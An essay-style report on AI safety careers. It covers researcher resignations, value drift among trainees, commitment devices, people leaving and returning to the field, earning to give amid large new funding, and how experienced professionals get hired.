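Most of the direct evidence from AI companies consists of public statements. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). He said that companies were not developing AI responsibly, and that some of the people building it think it could put human lives at risk before the end of the decade (ABC7 San Francisco, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

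Others had left with similar warnings before. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in February several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week. In September, some people who stayed also spoke out, which was new. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important members of Anthropic's staff openly agreed that the companies could be heading for disaster.

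Working at a frontier company evidently doesn't always make people less worried. But these are a few prominent people, and those who left in February had safety jobs, so their resignations are weak evidence about a trainee in a product job.

Someone can also stay worried without changing what they do. The staff who endorsed the warning and kept their jobs may think they can achieve more from inside. They may also stay for the pay or out of loyalty to colleagues, and we can't tell which from their statements. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in a newsletter that the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's announcement. The same newsletter covers OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. A survey that asked only about beliefs would show no drift among people who stayed worried, even if they never did any safety work.

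People who join a company worried and become less so are much harder to find, because resignations make the news but few people announce that they have stopped worrying. This also makes it hard to interpret Todd's remark that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety has left. Their concern may have lasted and driven them out, or some of those who stayed may have become less concerned, so observers stopped counting them among the worried.

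Training programmes could cheaply find out whether commitment lasts by surveying fellows on the last day and every year afterwards, wherever they work. The survey could ask how likely fellows think an AI catastrophe is, how much pay they would give up to work on preventing one, and how much safety work they have done in the past year. Programmes could then distinguish changes in belief from changes in motive or action. Fellows who narrowly missed a safety job would be the most informative, because programmes could compare them with those who narrowly got one.

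### Ways to preserve commitment

The most common advice is to stay in contact with people with the same aims and to keep doing some relevant work. Ten of Jurczyk's 18 interviewees mentioned activities such as taking part in local groups. Someone in an ordinary engineering job could do this through a part-time programme such as SPAR. Jurczyk advises against spending time only with members of one movement, because this can lead to groupthink, and suggests having friends who are trying to do good in any way.

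The law studies support this advice, though not conclusively. In the California survey's model, students who had interned at a public-interest organisation had a 27% chance of drifting, compared with 61% for those who hadn't. At Wisconsin, 39% of interested students who joined a social action programme took a public-interest job, compared with 16% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. In *Making Public Interest Lawyers in a Time of Crisis*, Albiston, Cummings and Abel (2021) surveyed a decade of graduates from six Californian law schools and found that work placements, summer jobs and extracurricular activities helped people stay in public-interest law over the long term. But keen students are more likely to do all these things. The State Bar acknowledges this problem, but notes that some committed students can't afford an unpaid internship.

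Better evidence comes from a lottery at New York University's law school. *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field 2009) compared two kinds of financial aid worth the same amount. Some students took out a loan, which the school would repay if they worked in public-interest law. Others had their tuition covered at the start and had to pay the school back if they didn't do such work. The rate of placement in public-interest law was 36% to 45% higher among students whose tuition was covered. Since the sums were equal, the difference probably arose because people dislike being in debt, even when somebody else has promised to pay it off.

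A funder could try something similar with safety trainees by paying for a master's degree or a year of retraining and asking for the money back if they went into capabilities work. This would probably do more than promising to repay their loans later. But it would be hard to administer, since the funder would have to decide whether post-training and evaluation jobs count as capabilities work, and it would penalise people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

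Savoie recommends commitment devices for money, such as automatic monthly donations or a donor-advised fund, an account from which money can go only to charity. These guarantee that the money reaches a charity even if the donor loses interest. They suit someone earning to give, but not someone saving to support their own independent research, who will need the money for rent.

Savoie also suggests gaining experience that is hard to use for anything else, for example by studying development economics instead of economics in general. This advice is risky for an unplaced graduate because, if safety jobs remain scarce, a narrow qualification could leave them with neither a safety job nor a good alternative. A job in AI evaluation or security at an ordinary company would be a compromise, since it builds skills that safety employers want and keeps other careers open.

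Any attempt to prevent value drift may also prevent people from correcting their mistakes. Jurczyk points out that people are poor judges of whether their own values have improved. Todd advises people to write down in advance what would change their minds, which may help, although nobody has tested it on people joining AI companies. Before starting, an engineer could list which test results would make them more worried about AI and which would make them less worried. If they feel much less worried two years later and none of the reassuring results have appeared, they should suspect that being in the job has changed their mind.

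## Leaving the field, earning to give and coming back

People who leave AI safety without ever getting a job in it mostly describe, in their published accounts, running out of money, energy or places to apply, not losing interest. Some plan to help by donating, but a small donation probably achieves less than it did a few years ago, because the large funders now have more money than they can quickly give away. Former trainees may be more useful if they return with experience in management, operations or security.

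### Who leaves, and for what

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a former software developer's failed attempt to move into AI safety in Canada. Burnt out from coding by early 2023, the developer took a master's degree in policy, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis, and spent a summer working in government. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation linked to the International AI Safety Report that had vacancies, but got no interviews. The developer gave up a year after the government placement ended, still puzzled that officials and researchers kept saying "you sound super-qualified". In hindsight, the developer thought that Canada had few such jobs and that employers would prefer someone who had already worked in AI governance.

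t14n, in *t14n's Shortform*, reports trying both research and engineering for several years before "giving up on working on AI safety in any capacity". Other fields employ technicians and assistants who make small contributions and get paid while they learn, t14n argues, but AI safety has few places for people who are good without being brilliant. One reader blamed a lack of funding. Another replied that it is much easier to be a useful member of the AI safety community than to work in the field full-time.

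rmoehn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes a four-year attempt to become a researcher from southern Japan, far from any research hub. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, paid for nine months of it, and then two grant funds said no. rmoehn had only a bachelor's degree and couldn't move for family reasons. The plan was to return to software, partly because a developer can tell when a program works, whereas research had left rmoehn full of doubt about whether it was useful.

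None of these three had a job at a safety organisation, though rmoehn's paid months count as safety work. They also don't mention finishing a late-stage fellowship, so a fellow with a paper and a mentor's reference might have done better.

People who resign from a post tend to have different reasons for leaving than people who can't find one. *Changing the world for the worse* is by someone who quit a job in effective altruism in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to race each other, and the writer feared that years of support for AI safety had mainly sped up capabilities. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, who had worked at Anthropic on flattery in models and defences against bioterrorism, was deliberately vague about his reasons in his resignation letter. More vacancies would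 have helped t14n, but not someone who has come to think the work is harmful.

Going back to an old profession may also get harder as AI changes the job market, so ordinary software work may not be a permanent fallback for trainees. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer whose attempt to enter the field began with worry about what AI was doing to web design. A former cybersecurity worker who spent a year on a grant also feared that the old jobs in software and security wouldn't come back if AI kept improving.

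### Why leavers are hard to count

When a researcher resigns from Anthropic, colleagues notice and journalists may write about it, but when someone stops looking for a safety job, no employer or programme finds out. On LinkedIn, a developer who spent a year retraining and then went back to software can look much like one who never left. Programmes rarely describe their alumni outside safety in any detail, so these people are left in an unexplained remainder.

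People who leave the field have little reason to write about leaving. Most career accounts come from people who eventually got a job, and Jay Bailey, who was hired in model evaluation, published a list of his setbacks partly to correct this bias. People who may apply again have a further reason to keep quiet. One experienced candidate interviewed in 2026 held back criticism of an organisation because it also served as a reference. In the same interviews, alumni of career-transition programmes said that meaningful numbers of their cohorts had decided there was no way into the field and gone elsewhere, but they gave no figures.

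### What a donation pays for

Someone earning to give donates their salary times their donation rate each year, and dividing that amount by the annual cost of a safety researcher gives the share of a researcher they can fund.

Many people who earn to give follow the Giving What We Can pledge of at least 10% of income. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that several of Anthropic's founders and senior staff have signed it. A software engineer in the United States with some experience might earn about $150,000 and, at 10%, would give $15,000 a year. That would fund a junior researcher for about ten weeks on the current MATS stipend, which comes to $76,800 a year before housing and computing, or for about three weeks as an employee who costs $250,000 a year in all.

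| Salary | Donation rate | Gift per year | Share of a researcher on a stipend | Share of an employed researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 5% | $7,500 | 10% | 3% |
| $150,000 | 10% | $15,000 | 20% | 6% |
| $150,000 | 50% | $75,000 | 98% | 30% |
| $350,000 | 10% | $35,000 | 46% | 14% |
| $350,000 | 50% | $175,000 | 228% | 70% |

The higher salary is the bottom of Anthropic's recent range for research engineers. Very few people give half their income. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) treats 50% as the usual amount, but one forum commenter remembered a survey in which the typical person earning to give donated about 5%. The commenter couldn't find the data, so this is weak evidence. If the figure is roughly right, most people earning to give donate enough each year to pay for a week or two of an employee's time.

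Small sums can still change what happens to one person. In 2020, AI Safety Camp accepted rmoehn and chose rmoehn's proposal for one of its teams, but rmoehn couldn't find the money to live on during the camp, from March to May. rmoehn budgeted $5,000 a month, so one engineer giving 10% of a $150,000 income could have covered all three months.

### Donating when money is plentiful

The case for earning to give was stronger when the field had little money. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. A plausible rough rule is that doubling a field's funding halves what one more dollar achieves. By that rule, the planned increase alone would cut the value of a small donation to about 40% of what it was in 2025.

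Anthropic's founders and employees may give far more. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at that valuation (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, it would equal a year's donations from about 75,000 engineers giving $15,000 each.

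Money on this scale is useful only if someone can find good projects to fund. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient's grantmakers routinely say a staff shortage limits how much they give. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. By that estimate, one extra grantmaker directs as much money as 2,000 of these engineers donate. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and wants to hire grantmakers, but it has little reason to exaggerate how much money it fails to spend.

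The windfall is not certain, and much of it will go to other causes. Pledges aren't legally binding, share prices can fall, and Pollard describes charities working on poverty and animal welfare that hope for some of the money. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Kaufman argued that donors should therefore give early, before their money becomes less important, and considered using savings to do so. This is good advice for people who already have savings, but a trainee who starts a software job in January will have earned only a few months' pay by the spring.

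*We need unhobbled donors*, by someone who works on communications and policy in AI safety, argues that individuals can still fund what the largest donors can't or won't. The clearest example is American elections, where the law caps direct gifts to a candidate at $7,000 per donor, so an engineer with $15,000 can give two candidates as much as a billionaire can. Individuals can give to lobbying groups, whose donors get no tax deduction. Individual donors can also decide in days, while a large funder may take three to six months.

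Some organisations also need money from people with no stake in AI companies. Transformer reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with on major decisions about risk. Transformer also says campaigners such as PauseAI are unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's shares. For these organisations, an engineer at a bank may be a more useful donor than a better-paid one at Anthropic.

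But 80,000 Hours warns that other funders may have turned down a neglected proposal for good reasons, and a donor with a full-time job has little time to check. A gift to a well-known charity is safer but may achieve little if a large funder would have covered the shortfall anyway. Former trainees have one advantage over other small donors, because they may know which of their fellow trainees do good work and need a few months' rent.

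### Coming back with experience

Seven months after announcing the decision to leave, rmoehn was coordinating applications for the fifth AI Safety Camp, the same programme rmoehn had been unable to attend for lack of money. The job was operations work and lasted about four months. When leaving, rmoehn had listed operations as fun, along with software development and probably management.

Rachel Weinberg took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided she wasn't interested in research, and worked in web development for a while. After running a conference in 2024, she founded The Curve, an AI conference, and she now works at the AI Futures Project. She and rmoehn both came back to organise things rather than do research. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but employers do say they lack people for this kind of work.

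Safety organisations increasingly advertise for experience that no fellowship gives. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* quotes several vacancies. Apollo Research wanted a head of communications with at least seven or eight years of senior experience, and the advocacy group Encode wanted a chief operating officer with close to ten years of experience. Kairos has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again, and it has ten openings in events, support for student groups, incubation and special projects. METR requires seven years of experience for its security post, and years in an ordinary engineering job count towards that total. The workshop also sought people with backgrounds in law, finance and government.

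Experience in less related fields can count too. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, worked in evaluation and consulting in London, and then found a full-time job in AI safety. Some employers are less open to such experience. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, has heard from several people that former officials are too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work.

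Two Generator residents organised the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September 2026 that paid for participants' travel. Participants were to meet people from safety organisations, learn what those organisations need, and get follow-up support. The workshop's announcement describes a clear path for researchers, from BlueDot through ARENA and SPAR to MATS, but gives the step after BlueDot for operations staff as "get hired, somehow".

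Over 700 people applied to the Lateral Workshop. Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop applications*, says that most of those who fell short hadn't absorbed the field's priorities. For instance, they worried about present-day harms that companies and governments already work on, while the reviewers were looking for an understanding of neglected future harms. Former fellows should find this much easier because they already know the field and some of the people in it. After five years of managing a team elsewhere, they could have both that knowledge and management experience, which few other applicants do.

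Other schemes take less time. In London, LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* offers meetings and shared working sessions for mid-career professionals who want to test their fit by working on real problems. Several charities, including Successif and High Impact Professionals, give free career advice online.

### What 18 experienced professionals found

Two rounds of interviews were held in 2026 on how people enter AI safety. The second covered 18 experienced professionals trying to move into the field and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, and 13 of them called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

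One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Nine applicants didn't know which of their achievements employers would count. Five people involved in hiring described questions that tested familiarity with the community more than professional skill, such as which events a candidate had attended. A returning trainee would do well on such questions, though it isn't clear that this is good for the employer.

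Employers also had trouble hiring. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Some preferred to leave a job empty for months rather than risk hiring the wrong person.

Seven of the 18 had come to feel they couldn't keep trying. Five were building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three were considering it. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. These proportions may make prospects for experienced entrants in general look worse than they are, since most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had already found a job from those still looking.

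*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the usual route fails experienced people because they must quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no promise of work afterwards. It proposes inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, then funding their move and matching them with co-founders. A sceptical reader replied that the difficulty is useful because it selects for commitment, but conceded that family responsibilities stop some committed people. Long hiring processes also seem a poor test of commitment, because they favour people with savings.

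### When leaving is the right result

A mid-career job seeker with a background in operations wrote *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*. A reader told him that staying in his career and donating would achieve more than "job searching for year upon year". He agreed that this might achieve more, and do so sooner.

Whether the reader was right depends mainly on the chance of getting a safety job. Suppose an engineer can leave now and donate $15,000 a year for six years, or search full-time for one more year with a 10% chance of getting a safety job. If hired, they would get 20% more done than the next candidate in each of the following five years. If not, they would go back to engineering and donate $15,000 a year for five years. If employing a researcher costs $250,000 a year, leaving now pays for 0.36 of a year's research. Searching produces 0.37 on average, so the two options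 are about equal.

If money is so plentiful that donations do half as much good, searching is worth 0.24 and leaving is worth 0.18. But if the chance of a job is only 2%, leaving is slightly better even with donations at half value. The result changes most if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty. An engineer with a 10% chance of filling such a post should keep looking, because the search is then worth about 0.77 with donations at full value. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the effect of another year of rejection on a person's health and savings. But they show why someone who regularly reaches final interviews should keep searching for longer than someone who never gets a first interview.

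Leaving can be the right choice for the person. The Canadian developer expects not to regret the attempt, having rediscovered what it was like to be good at something, and thinks a lot of people need to try and fail for some to succeed. The field may lose little if an equally good candidate takes the next vacancy, but it loses more if the person leaving is one of the few who could have run a team. Some programmes try to help people judge whether to leave. Kairos, for example, has worded its decisions to nudge applicants who might do more good elsewhere to consider other options, while encouraging those who might read too much into one rejection.

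To find out whether the right people leave, a programme would have to record when and why each graduate stopped applying, how many applications they had made and how far they got. It would also need to record what they did next, how much they donated and whether they would come back for a particular kind of job. With their permission, it could list graduates in a shared directory like the one a Generator resident is developing. An employer looking for an operations manager in 2029 could then find a 2026 fellow who had since become one.

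The most useful comparison would be between graduates who stopped searching after a year and those who had got equally far by then but carried on. If those who carried on rarely found a job in the second year, programmes could tell later graduates to stop sooner.
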